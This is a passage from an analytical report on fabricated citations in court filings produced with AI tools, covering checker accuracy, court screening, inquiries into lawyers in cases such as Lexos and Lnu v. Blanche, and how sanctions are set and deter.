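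On its own, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best text-generating model, chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of items. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model called pplx-decider gave the same one, wrong holdings fell to 9.4% and the cost rose by only about 1%. But people had more to review, because the share of items sent to them even though the right holding was there rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong citation is compared with an unnecessary check. Demir found that if a wrong citation is ten times as bad, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the items to a person and cuts wrong holdings to about 2% or less. Lawyers might accept this for their own drafts, since they have to read the cases anyway. It would be less practical for a court clerk who checks other people's filings. About 31% of Demir's items had no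 right answer, and if filings contain fewer errors, an even larger share of the clerk's reviews would be unnecessary. The clerk could instead check only citations that both models reject, which should reduce false alarms but let more errors through.

Cost and confidentiality need not rule out this kind of check. Many firms can't send client documents to an outside service, so Demir trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate Jev's probabilities. Training took about 90 minutes on one workstation graphics card. The copy was almost as accurate as Jev (63.8% against 63.9%), but it also repeats Jev's mistakes.

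### What a checker cannot look up

The gaps in free databases cause even more trouble when software checks citations in bulk. Suppose a court ran a plain lookup of 1,000 citations, 20 of them invented, and used CourtListener, which lacks about one real citation in ten. Even if the lookup caught all 20, it would also flag about 100 real cases, so only about one in six flagged citations would be invented.

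Better agents make fewer mistakes when a real case is missing from the database. The LePhantomCite test set includes 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 65.9% of them as hallucinated, apparently because it treated a missing entry as proof. GPT-5 mislabeled 25%, and Claude Code 10.9%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 through other sources and left 33 undecided, which is the right answer when there isn't enough evidence. Claude Code often searched for the case by its content instead of its number, which avoids many false alarms but leaves the number unchecked.

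Fake citations often have Westlaw-style numbers, which free databases tend to lack. A quick review of recent entries on Charlotin's list in Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* found that most filings with invented citations had at least one in the Westlaw style. A free checker's largest gap is therefore in a kind of citation that is often faked. Commercial tools can fill part of this gap. According to LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025), Clearbrief matches Westlaw numbers to cases in LexisNexis and two other databases, and lets the user upload a copy when it can't display the case.

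Page numbers cause a separate problem, because the official ones often come from a commercial publisher's layout and free copies may omit them. When GPT-5 checked a brief that cited pages 608–09 of *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, it found both quoted phrases in the opinion. The free copy had no page markers, so GPT-5 did not judge whether the cited pages were correct.

Canada has gone further in making its case law available. CanLII, a free nonprofit database, covers every Canadian jurisdiction and is generally complete for decisions after 2001. An Ontario tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". But when Liu and colleagues wrote about it in May 2026, CanLII did not allow automated access by agents, so citation-checking software could not use the free database that would suit it best.

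A complete database would still not show whether a decision remains good law. Lawyers check that with a citator, a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned or weakened a case. The established citators require a subscription, and Hicks says Free Law Project is still building a free one. Hicks also cites research by the legal AI company Harvey, which found that even the strongest models sometimes rely on decisions that courts have set aside. LePhantomCite has no category for this error, so a checker could get a perfect score and still approve an argument based on an overturned case.

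Some judges search further than any of these tools do before they call a case fake. Stateline's *As AI-generated fake content mars legal cases, states want guardrails* (2026) describes how Jeffrey Goffinet, a county judge in Illinois, searched two legal research systems for a case and then looked for it in the printed volume at the courthouse library.

### Screening by courts

No court appears to have published results from software that checks the citations in incoming filings, but some courts screen filings for other things. *Improving document processing with automation*, from the National Center for State Courts, describes software that checks whether electronic filings meet the minimum standards for acceptance. A Texas court adopted it because its clerks could not keep up. Liu and colleagues mention tools that Stanford and Los Angeles County developed to find defects in default judgments,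 the rulings a court can make when one side doesn't respond. They suggest that courts try something similar for citations, at or before filing.

Companies already sell courts software that checks citations. eCourtDate's *AI Filing Detection Software* advertises a product that flags citations it can't verify and sends them to court staff, who make every decision. The product also looks for signs that AI wrote the text, which are much less reliable evidence. A clerk can check a citation by looking up the case, but has no comparable way to confirm who or what wrote a paragraph. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that in a Stanford study of complaints filed in Santa Clara County in 2026, one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same documents, depending on its settings.

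National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could* proposes that filers attach a copy of every case they cite, so that the court's filing system can compare the copies with the list of citations. This would avoid the gaps in free databases, and an honest filer who couldn't find a copy would discover the problem before filing. But it would not stop someone from attaching an invented opinion, as the lawyers in *Mata* did when Judge Castel asked for copies. The system would still need to compare each attachment with a trusted source.

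Automatically rejecting filings would be a bad use of any current checker. At Claude Code's estimated rate of 6.4 false alarms per 100 correct citations, a flawless brief with 30 citations would have about an 86% chance of triggering at least one if the alarms were independent. Warning filers before they submit would be safer, because they know which case they meant and can correct a typo in seconds without using the clerk's time. But a warning only helps if the filer then reads the case. Otherwise, a filer could clear an alarm about a quotation by deleting the quotation marks, as the lawyer did in *Leiske v. Kidd*.

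## Questioning the filer and deciding who answers for the error

A judge can't tell from a false citation alone whether a lawyer mistyped it, copied it from an old brief or pasted it from a chatbot, so the judge has to ask. US courts mostly follow the steps Judge Castel took in *Mata*: a demand for copies of the cases, an order to show cause, sworn explanations, a hearing and written findings.

### From the first question to the findings

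Asking for copies is an easy first test, because a lawyer who has read a case can usually produce it in minutes. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, Judge Sharion Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi could not find six of the cited cases, four cited by the city's lawyers and two by their opponents. In December 2025 she told both sides to supply them. Instead, the lawyers asked to file corrected briefs and admitted that they had relied on AI without checking its output.

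The demand can be part of an order to show cause, as it was in *Withers*. A judge who acts under Rule 11 without a request from the other side must describe the specific conduct at issue, and cannot make the filer pay the opponent's legal fees under that rule. In some places the judge must also find more than carelessness. Federal courts in New York require bad faith in this situation, because the filer has had no chance to withdraw the document. Courts in Kansas ask only whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed it, so an honest but careless lawyer can face a Rule 11 sanction there for a mistake that would not justify one in New York.

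The order also determines what the court will learn. In *Hill v. Workday* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wanted to know where the false citations came from, and how and why they got into the brief. A narrower order might have produced an apology without that explanation.

*Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, shows how much sworn explanations can add. Lexos, which was suing over patents on changing a website cursor's image, filed a brief defending its expert witness, and Overstock pointed out false citations in it. Eight days later, Lexos asked to correct the brief and disclosed that one of its lawyers, Sandeep Seth, had used AI. Judge Julie Robinson did not notice the problem for several months because nothing in the court's list of filings indicated misconduct. She then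 found Seth's explanation insufficient, since four other lawyers had also signed the brief, and ordered all five to answer separately under penalty of perjury.

Their answers showed who had written each part, who had read it and who had been abroad on vacation. Seth said he had used ChatGPT twice, first to find cases that fitted his facts and then to take the role of a judge and "write an order that denies the motion to strike with caselaw support". He matched eight of the eleven problems Robinson listed to one search or the other, but did not account for the other three. His second prompt specified the conclusion before the model had found any law, which may have encouraged it to invent some, though nobody tested this.

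Robinson also checked Seth's claim that people wrote about 95% of the brief. She compared the original with the corrected version and found that every citation had come from ChatGPT, apart from generic references to the standard for expert evidence.

A hearing lets the judge follow up on an answer. In *Withers*, the city's lead lawyer, Kathryn Williams, said her firm's research software covered the states where the firm usually practiced, which did not include Mississippi. When Judge Aycock asked why she had used it for a Mississippi case, Williams said it was supposed to cover the region. Aycock believed the first answer. The hearing also revealed that the firm's policy required lawyers to verify the software's output.

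A court can reach its findings without establishing whether anyone used AI. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* reports that two lawyers in *Whiting v. City of Athens* refused to comply with a show-cause order from the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit. The judges sanctioned the lawyers for the false citations without expressly attributing the citations to AI.

### Why denying AI use makes things worse

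The Ninth Circuit's *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), an order of 3 June against two California immigration lawyers, contains the fullest explanation of why candour matters. Mike Sethi had signed a brief that cited two invented cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". The government's lawyers did not flag them. Sethi's colleague, William Rounds, noticed the problem while preparing for oral argument. Sethi then called the citations typographical errors and filed a motion to replace them with *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. These cases had similar names but different references, and neither supported the main point for which he had cited its invented counterpart.

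At the hearing, Rounds said three times that nobody had used AI. Within two minutes, under further questioning, he conceded that it was "possible". He then disclosed that a brief writer without a law licence had drafted the document and that no licensed lawyer had read the cases. In their written response, both men accepted that AI was the probable source but said they had believed the typing explanation. The judges inferred that the lawyers had known this explanation was false, because no plausible slip turns *Udo* into "Eduardo" and also changes the volume.

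The Ninth Circuit starts from the duty a lawyer takes on by signing a filing. A competent lawyer must "read and reason", whoever or whatever wrote the draft, so a false citation breaks the same rules whether it came from a chatbot or a person. Blaming a typo doesn't excuse a fabricated case, and if that explanation is false, the lawyer has also misled the court. "There is no upside to denying the use of generative AI," the judges wrote. They fined the two lawyers $2,500 each, suspended both from practising before the court for six months, and said that an early, honest disclosure might have led to lighter sanctions.

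That argument is strongest once a judge is asking questions. Before then, a quiet correction may well work. If the judges had granted Sethi's motion, the invented cases would have disappeared from the argument without explanation. The order is meant to prevent this by requiring lawyers to tell the court and the opponent immediately, describe the error and disclose its source. In another case, Sethi had replaced two invented citations and called them only "errors", which the judges held was not enough.

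Other courts look at what the lawyer does before a judge intervenes. NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026) describes *Ledoux v. Outliers*, in which the opposing lawyer pointed out the errors, but the filer did little about them until the court issued a show-cause order.

Honesty still has limited value as a defence. Seth admitted using AI and took all the blame, yet he received the largest fine in *Lexos*. In *Withers*, Kathleen Wilson, who represented the plaintiff, also admitted what she had done and apologised on 20 January 2026. On 16 and 18 March she filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that contained invented cases and statutes. Aycock did not count these filings when she set the penalty, but concluded that the apology was insincere. The conduct of Wilson's co-counsel, Shauncey Ridgeway, seems better evidence of a change in practice. After the show-cause order, she had every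 citation in their client's filings checked, which revealed more errors.

### Several signatures, one duty

Courts divide the penalty among the people who signed a filing, but each signer has the full duty to check it. *Lexos* and *Withers* together show the outcomes for nine lawyers. Most large US cases of this kind involve both the lawyers who do the work and local counsel, who belong to the court's bar and sponsor colleagues from other states.

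| Lawyer | Role | What the court found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seth (*Lexos*) | Wrote the brief | Used ChatGPT twice and checked nothing | $5,000 and removal from the case |
| Kula (*Lexos*) | Senior lawyer | Signed without reading | $3,000 |
| Joe (*Lexos*) | Lead lawyer and head of his firm | Signed without reading | $3,000 and an order to set up checking procedures |
| Cooper (*Lexos*) | Local counsel | Read the brief but did not check the citations | $1,000 |
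| Doell (*Lexos*) | Junior associate | Made small edits; his superiors did not ask him to check the law | Public admonishment only |
| Williams (*Withers*) | Wrote the city's briefs | Ignored her firm's rule on verification | $3,500, removal and a two-year ban from the court |
| Wilson (*Withers*) | Wrote the plaintiff's brief | Used an AI drafting tool and checked nothing | $2,500, removal, a two-year ban and a training course |
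| Ridgeway (*Withers*) | Local counsel for the plaintiff | Signed without checking the citations | $1,000 and removal |
| McClinton (*Withers*) | Local counsel for the city | Let Williams add his signature to briefs he had not seen | $1,000 and removal |

In both cases, the lawyers who had used AI paid the most on their teams. For the other lawyers, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas gave considerable weight to whether they accepted the duty to check citations. Cooper acknowledged that he should have checked them and voluntarily gave up serving as local counsel for a year. Kula and Joe argued that their firm banned AI and that they had no reason to suspect Seth. But Cooper had also read the brief, so his lower fine doesn't show how much the acknowledgement reduced it.

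Robinson wrote that lawyers who had not reviewed the briefs could have avoided the risk by not signing. Kula and Joe could have done that, but Cooper could not, because the Kansas court requires local counsel to sign whatever visiting lawyers file. Cooper received the drafts on the day they were due, which left little time to read the cases. Doell had also broken the rule, but Robinson accepted that a junior associate could hardly second-guess a lawyer with 30 years' experience.

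A sensible objection to making every signer responsible for everything is that a client may end up paying five lawyers to read the same cases. But the looser arrangement failed badly in *Lexos*, where five people signed and nobody checked the citations. A team could reasonably assign one person to verify the citations and have the others confirm that it was done. Courts have not clearly said that this would be enough, and the *Lexos* court warned that blind reliance on a colleague can violate Rule 11.

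The distinction between careless and dishonest lawyers is also less clear than the table suggests. Aycock found that Wilson and Williams had acted in bad faith, while the two local lawyers had been merely negligent. Aycock disbelieved Wilson's claim that she did not know AI could invent cases, but also wrote that she "knew, or reasonably should have known" the risk. "Should have known" normally describes negligence. Ignorance is hard to believe after three years of publicity, but a finding of bad faith would be stronger if it rested on evidence of what the lawyer actually knew. There was such evidence against Williams, in the firm's policy and the AI training she had attended.

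### Firm leaders and regulators

England's High Court has said it will also question the people in charge. *Ayinde v Haringey*, decided in June 2025, dealt with two cases under the court's power to enforce lawyers' duties to it. In one, a trainee barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against a London council. In the other, a solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The judges referred the lawyers to their regulators. They held that the trainee's conduct met the threshold for contempt of court but did not start proceedings, partly because of her inexperience and questions about her supervision.

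The judges said that guidance alone had not solved the problem. They called for practical measures from regulators and leaders of the profession, such as managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers, and warned that future inquiries would cover whether those leaders had met their responsibilities. English courts have continued to make referrals. Charlotin's list includes *Cork v Smith*, from May 2026, in which a lawyer was publicly admonished and referred to the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

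American firm leaders have comparable duties. In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association's ethics committee applied existing professional rules to generative AI. According to the passage Robinson quotes in *Lexos*, managers must set clear policies on AI use, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts, including training, to see that lawyers and other staff comply. The opinion is advisory, but Robinson relied on it when she ordered Joe to create procedures for checking citations and file a description of them with the court.

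She also explained why his existing policy was inadequate. The policy banned AI, but Joe did not say how the firm enforced the ban, and the policy did not bind lawyers from other firms who worked on the same brief. Sethi said his firm also had a ban, but he and Rounds admitted that they did not normally check their writers' citations. A rule requiring someone to read every cited case would have caught the errors in both firms, whether or not anybody admitted using AI.

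A firm's response to an error can help it avoid sanctions. In an Oregon trademark case, an associate at Buchalter accepted sole responsibility for two false citations in a document signed only by the firm's lawyers. ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame* reports that the judge was satisfied with the firm's corrective steps and imposed no formal sanctions.

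Referral to a regulator starts a separate process, because a court can bar a lawyer from its own cases but the licensing authority decides whether they can keep practising. Aycock sent her order to three state bars, and the Ninth Circuit sent its order to California's. Robinson left the question of professional misconduct to the authorities in the states where Seth was licensed, and told him to report himself.

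At least some lawyers have then faced discipline, where an evasive answer to a judge can count against them a second time. In *Tercero v. Sacramento Logistics* (2025), a federal case in the Eastern District of California, an attorney named Ardestani said that eight errors came from mistakenly putting quotation marks around case summaries. She later suggested that she might have miscopied handwritten notes. The judge sanctioned her $1,500. Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse* reports that the state bar court then treated her lack of candour as an aggravating factor, weighed against 14 years without discipline and evidence of good character.

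In May 2026 the Oklahoma Supreme Court publicly reprimanded a lawyer over ChatGPT output that included four fabricated cases. That was the only completed disciplinary case among the 50 newest entries on Charlotin's list at the end of that month. Four others recorded referrals to a regulator. The list tracks court decisions and has no column for the result of a referral, so it can't show how often regulators act.

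### Why the maker of the tool is missing

As in *Mata*, none of these inquiries required an answer from an AI company. The judge can decide whether the lawyer broke Rule 11 without learning why the software failed, so has little reason to bring in its maker. A lawyer who wanted to pass on the cost would normally need a separate claim against the maker, and would have to deal with the maker's warnings to users. O'Neal reports in *Judge Cancels Trial After Both Sides Submitted Filings With AI Hallucinations* that the company behind First Drafts, the tool Wilson used, told the New York Times it had warned users to verify the tool's work independently.

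Another route is to hold the AI developer liable, which an insurer is attempting in a pending lawsuit. Nippon Life (2026) sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago in March 2026. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim in January 2024, and a year later her lawyer told her she could not reopen it. Nippon says she then represented herself and used ChatGPT to produce 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices. It alleges that OpenAI practised law without a licence, interfered with the settlement contract and abused the court process. Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law* reports that Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

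OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in May. It argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself with ChatGPT's help, and that the quality of her arguments was "a question of her actions" for the judge in her own case, as quoted in The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*. It also noted that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. Nippon never agreed to that with OpenAI, so the disclaimer may protect OpenAI less against an opponent who bore the cost of the filings than against the user.

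*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that the case was still pending on 9 October 2026. A 1917 Illinois law bans corporations from providing legal services, and Kalish considers it the obvious fit, but Nippon relied on an older law written for unlicensed individuals. OpenAI could win because Nippon chose the wrong statute, which would leave the larger question open.

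Even if Nippon wins, the ruling might do little about the errors in *Lexos*. Nippon's licensing claim alleges that a company gave legal help directly to a member of the public, but Seth was a licensed lawyer who chose to adopt the output as his own work. Holding a developer responsible for false citations there would probably require a different legal theory, such as a defective product or misleading advertising.

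### What the inquiry reveals about the model

These proceedings are good at establishing who signed a filing and who checked it, but they reveal much less about the software. Pfefferkorn studied 114 US cases involving lawyers and found the tool identified in only 34. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those, Westlaw products in six and Anthropic's Claude in five, and some cases involved more than one tool. These counts don't show which tools are more reliable, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers wrote with each.

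This had not improved by May 2026, when only six of the 50 newest entries on Charlotin's list named a tool. Five of the six were among the 20 entries involving lawyers, and one was among the 30 involving people without a lawyer.

The inquiries also help show who the filers are. Half of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample were solo practices, and five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including one whom courts called out four times in 30 days. That information could help a regulator decide where to offer training or make checks. But some of the firm sizes are guesses based on a firm's name or website, and the sample leaves out lawyers whose errors nobody caught.

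In *Lnu*, the invented "Eduardo v. Garland" appeared with the same volume and page number in two of Sethi's briefs. A model may have produced the same fake twice, which would point to a repeatable fault in the model, or a writer may have copied it from one brief into the other, which would point to the firm's reuse of old text. An investigator would want to know which happened, but the order does not settle it and contains no account from whoever wrote either brief. The order cites the study by Magesh and colleagues on the causes of hallucination in general, but gives each of the Westlaw and Lexis tools the other's error rate.

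These gaps limit what others can learn from the cases. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, could list the developer in *Lnu* only as "Large language model developers". For *Lexos*, it names OpenAI and ChatGPT. Neither order gives a model version, so a developer could not tell which system to examine or whether a later release had fixed the problem.

Judges could get much of the missing information by using the show-cause order to ask for the product and version, the date, the full conversation, and whether the tool had searched a legal database. They would need to protect client confidences and legal strategy, perhaps by reading the conversation privately. Some filers will have deleted it, and rerunning an old prompt may give a different answer. Still, the extra questions would add little work to an inquiry that already demands sworn statements. The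 Ninth Circuit ordered Sethi's firm to disclose the name of any AI tool it uses for its filings over the next two years, but the court's order does not name the tool that invented "Eduardo v. Garland".

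## Choosing a penalty

Once a judge knows who filed a false citation and who failed to check it, the penalty depends partly on which legal power the judge uses. Each power has its own test for fault and its own limits on what the judge can order.

### What Rule 11 allows

Rule 11 dates from 1938. Until 1983, a lawyer broke it only by acting in bad faith, so someone who had done no research could escape punishment by pleading good intentions. Lawyers called this the "pure heart, empty head" defence, according to *Rule 11 Is No Match for Generative AI* (Gunder, 2024). The 1983 version introduced an objective test of whether the lawyer had made a reasonable inquiry, and it required judges to punish every violation. Critics complained that this discouraged new legal arguments and produced too many side disputes about sanctions, and the Supreme Court softened the rule in 1993.

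The 1993 version of Rule 11, which still applies, lets judges decide whether to punish a violation. An opponent who wants sanctions must first send the motion to the filer, then wait 21 days before filing it with the court. If the filer withdraws or corrects the document in that time, the opponent can't file the motion and loses the chance to recover legal fees through it. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that people could now file reckless papers knowing they had nothing to lose.

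A judge who acts without a motion doesn't have to offer the 21 days. The committee that drafted the 1993 changes therefore expected judges to act on their own mostly in situations "akin to a contempt of court". Federal appeals courts disagree about what that phrase requires. The First Circuit asks only whether the filer broke the rule. The Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits require conduct similar to contempt, so judges there can't punish mere negligence but can punish "deliberate indifference to obvious facts". The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has the strictest test and requires bad faith.

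David Schwartz avoided a sanction under the Second Circuit's test after citing three fake cases in a motion for Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer. Cohen had found the cases with Google's chatbot Bard, which he took for a "super-charged search engine", and sent them to Schwartz, who assumed another lawyer had found them. In March 2024 the judge ruled that Schwartz had been extremely careless at most, which did not amount to bad faith.

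The rule covers written filings in federal civil cases, but not what lawyers say in court or their motions about discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence. It also doesn't let a judge fine a client for a lawyer's bad legal argument.

### Powers outside Rule 11

When Rule 11 doesn't apply, a federal judge can use the court's inherent power to protect its own proceedings. This normally requires bad faith or its equivalent, such as serious recklessness. A federal statute also lets judges charge lawyers for the extra costs they cause by prolonging a case "unreasonably and vexatiously".

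Under Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 38, appeals courts can make someone who brings a frivolous appeal pay damages and up to double the other side's costs. They can also borrow the Rule 11 standard, as the Second Circuit did in *Park v. Kim* (2024) when it referred a lawyer for discipline over one invented case.

The choice of power mattered in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, was suing Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prison system. Johnson's lawyers noticed that two of Dunn's motions seemed to contain fabricated citations. Matthew Reeves, a partner at Dunn's law firm, Butler Snow, had added citations from ChatGPT to a colleague's drafts without checking them, against the firm's policy. The colleague who signed the motions checked Reeves's edits for style and facts but didn't check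 the citations. The head of their practice group skimmed one motion. Neither knew that Reeves had used AI.

Because these were discovery motions, Judge Anna Manasco could not use Rule 11. She used the court's inherent power instead, and found that all three lawyers' recklessness amounted to bad faith. She publicly reprimanded them, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. They also had to send her order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in every pending case, and to every lawyer at Butler Snow, according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*.

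Under Rule 11, Judge Manasco could have imposed only the penalty needed for deterrence. The court's inherent power also let her cite the need to vindicate its authority. The firm's repeated warnings about AI counted against the lawyers. She wrote that such an avoidable lapse "underscores the need for more than a fine and reprimand", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025). The same warnings protected the firm, which she did not sanction, although under Rule 11 a firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations.

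### From a warning to dismissal

Judges can combine penalties, and usually do. The table gives one example of each main kind.

| Penalty | Case | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | *Strike 3 Holdings v. Doe* (2025) | Told a lawyer who had cited three non-existent cases that a repeat could bring sanctions |
| Training course | *In re Martin* (2025) | Sent a bankruptcy lawyer and a senior partner on an AI course, with a $5,500 fine |
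| Fine | *Mid Central v. HoosierVac* (2025) | Charged one lawyer $6,000 for invented citations in three briefs |
| Opponent's fees | *ByoPlanet v. Johansson* (2025) | Ordered a lawyer to pay $85,567.75 for the other side's work across four cases |
| Reprimand | *Shelton v. Parkland Health* (2025) | Formally admonished the lawyer, with no fine |
| Disqualification | *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive* (2025) | Removed a lawyer who had cited two non-existent cases, with no fine |
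| Referral | *Park v. Kim* (2024) | Sent the lawyer to a disciplinary panel and made her tell her client |
| Dismissal | *Thomas v. Pangburn* (2023) | Dismissed the claim of a man without a lawyer, which had already failed on its merits |

Most of these examples come from *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026), the fullest public survey of the penalties. It lists 50 federal cases up to November 2025 in which a judge considered punishing a lawyer under Rule 11 for hallucinated material. Judges imposed Rule 11 sanctions in 43 of them and used other powers in two more. Thirty-one cases involved fines payable to the court, ranging from $250 to $7,500, with a median of $2,000 per case. One of the two $7,500 fines was only a magistrate judge's recommendation.

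The amounts rise sharply when the lawyer has to pay the opponent's fees, as happened in ten of the 43 cases. Rule 11 allows this only when the opponent has filed a motion, but judges started the proceedings in all 50 cases. Some judges relied on other powers to award fees. A Michigan judge instead acknowledged that fines should ordinarily go to the court, but said she preferred that "the penalty go to the party most directly injured".

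Three rulings by trial and appeals courts in 2025 and 2026 show how much the severity of penalties can vary. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit fined Heather Hersh, a Dallas lawyer, $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian*. The appeal was about sanctions against her firm for a poorly researched complaint, and she had used AI to draft much or all of the reply brief without checking it. The brief contained 21 errors, and the judges called her explanations "evasive, misleading, and sanctionable", according to Mealey's *5th Circuit Sanctions Lawyer $2,500 After Finding AI Errors* (2026). She first denied using AI, then said she had used it only to tidy her prose. Legal Newsline reports that she might have avoided the fine by being honest.

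A month later, in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the Sixth Circuit fined the two lawyers who had defied its show-cause order $15,000 each over more than two dozen false citations and misstatements. It also ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees for the appeal and twice its costs.

The most expensive of the three is *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. The plaintiff's lawyers filed three briefs containing 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations. The federal trial judge permanently dismissed her claims, and her lawyers owed about $110,000, most of it for the opponents' legal fees.

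### A price for each false citation

Oregon's Court of Appeals has tried to make fines more predictable by setting a price for each error. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio* (2025), it charged $500 for each invented citation and $1,000 for each invented quotation. The lawyer had two of the first and one of the second, so the fine was

$$2 \times \$500 + 1 \times \$1{,}000 = \$2{,}000$$

The judge in *Couvrette* used the same rates, charging $7,500 for fifteen invented cases and $8,000 for eight invented quotations. Together, these came to $15,500, about a seventh of the total bill.

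Fining lawyers more for fabricated quotations makes sense because they are harder to catch. Setting a fine for each type of error also lets lawyers estimate the total in advance, and lawyers who make the same errors pay the same amount.

But a penalty based only on the number of errors leaves out other things judges care about. At Oregon's prices, the five citations in *Johnson v. Dunn* would have cost $2,500 if all five were invented, whether or not the firm had warned its lawyers. The 21 fabricated quotations in the opening brief in *Noland* would have cost $21,000, about twice what the California court imposed. A price list would work better as a starting point, with the judge lowering the penalty for prompt disclosure or raising it for evasion and repeat offences.

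### What a penalty has to outweigh

Rule 11 aims to deter, so it is worth asking when a penalty makes checking worthwhile for a lawyer who cares only about money. Let *C* be the cost of checking a brief, *e* the chance that an unchecked brief contains at least one false citation, *d* the chance that someone catches it and a judge punishes the lawyer, and *S* the penalty. Checking pays if

$$C < e \times d \times S$$

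If a brief has 20 citations and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, looking up every citation might take a minute each and cost $100 in total. Reading enough of each case to confirm what it says might take 15 minutes per case, for a total of $1,500.

To estimate *e*, suppose that each citation has an independent 6.57% chance of being invented, the rate Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1. The chance of at least one invented citation among 20 is then 1 − 0.9343²⁰, or about 74%. The table shows how high *d* must be for checking to be worthwhile.

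| Type of check | Cost | Chance of punishment needed at $5,000 | Chance needed at $110,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up each reference | $100 | 2.7% | 0.12% |
| Read each case | $1,500 | 40% | 1.8% |

Even a $5,000 penalty gives this lawyer a reason to look up references, unless false citations almost never lead to punishment. It gives much less reason to read the cases, which is the only way to catch a misstated holding. These figures probably understate the benefit of reading, because *e* leaves out real cases that the model misrepresents. Nobody has measured how often judges punish filers for misrepresenting real cases.

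This formula multiplies the chance of punishment by the size of the penalty, so a change in one can offset a change in the other. A lawyer who files a brief with a false citation loses $2,200 on average whether the risk is a 2% chance of paying $110,000 or a 44% chance of paying $5,000. A court that had clerks look up every citation might therefore deter as much as one that occasionally imposed a record penalty. Checking every citation would also catch errors before a judge relied on them, and would not place the burden of deterrence on the few lawyers who happened to be caught.

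Better models make errors rarer, but they can also weaken a lawyer's incentive to read the cases. At the 1.23% error rate of the best model from mid-2024, the chance of a false citation in the brief falls to about 22%. If a false citation always brought a $5,000 penalty, the lawyer would pay an average of $1,100 a brief in penalties, less than the $1,500 it costs to read the cases.

The same calculation applies when lawyers decide whether to admit a mistake. A lawyer may discover an invented case in a brief after filing it, when nobody else has noticed. If the chance of punishment is 10% and the penalty is $5,000, staying silent costs $500 on average. Confessing saves the lawyer money only if the penalty for a confessed error is below $500. Courts that want early disclosure therefore need to reduce the penalty for it sharply, by more than 90% in this example.

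Real lawyers also worry about their reputation and their clients, so any penalty deters them more than the fine alone would. But the calculation assumes that they know the risk. Steven Schwartz, who did the research in *Mata*, said he could not fathom that ChatGPT would invent cases. A lawyer who believes that *e* is zero has no reason to check, so a penalty can influence that lawyer only by publicising the danger.

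### Whether Rule 11 reaches careless lawyers

Gunder argued in 2024 that most careless AI users would escape sanctions under Rule 11. If an opponent noticed the error, the filer would withdraw the document within 21 days. If a judge noticed it, the filer's ignorance of how chatbots work would be negligence, which is not serious enough to resemble contempt. The court in *Mata* punished the lawyers mainly for hiding the problem, so the case was not a counterexample.

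*Cohen* fits that prediction, but most later cases don't. Judges imposed Rule 11 sanctions in 43 of the 50 cases on Rodriguez's list. Even in the Second Circuit, which has a demanding bad-faith test, they did so in six of eight. Gunder also says every circuit except the Second uses the contempt comparison, while Rodriguez finds that most use the ordinary reasonableness test. The First Circuit's position, which Gunder mentions in passing, supports Rodriguez on at least that court.

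Timing may explain some of the difference. In early 2023, few lawyers knew that a chatbot could invent a case. After hundreds of rulings and news stories, filing a chatbot's citations unread looks more like "deliberate indifference to obvious facts", which meets the contempt comparison even though the rule hasn't changed.

Gunder's point about withdrawal is harder to test because Rodriguez left out cases that ended in a warning, and no list of rulings can include errors that filers withdrew before a judge heard about them. But none of the 50 cases began with an opponent's motion, which is what we would expect if opponents found the 21-day procedure useless or if filers regularly used it to withdraw their errors. Rule 11 seems to work when a judge starts the process, but its use by opponents seems to leave almost no record.

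### Whether the penalties are too weak

Rodriguez thinks current penalties are too small and too inconsistent to deter. For example, three lawyers on the list each cited three non-existent cases. One, in *Hall v. Academy Charter School*, received no sanction because the judge found no bad faith. Another, in *Cojom v. Roblen*, paid $500. The third, in *Oneto v. Watson*, paid $1,000, took a course and had to notify the client and the state bar. Differences in candour or experience might justify some of the variation, but the outcome in *Hall* depended on the Second Circuit's bad-faith test, and a lawyer in Boston would have faced a stricter one.

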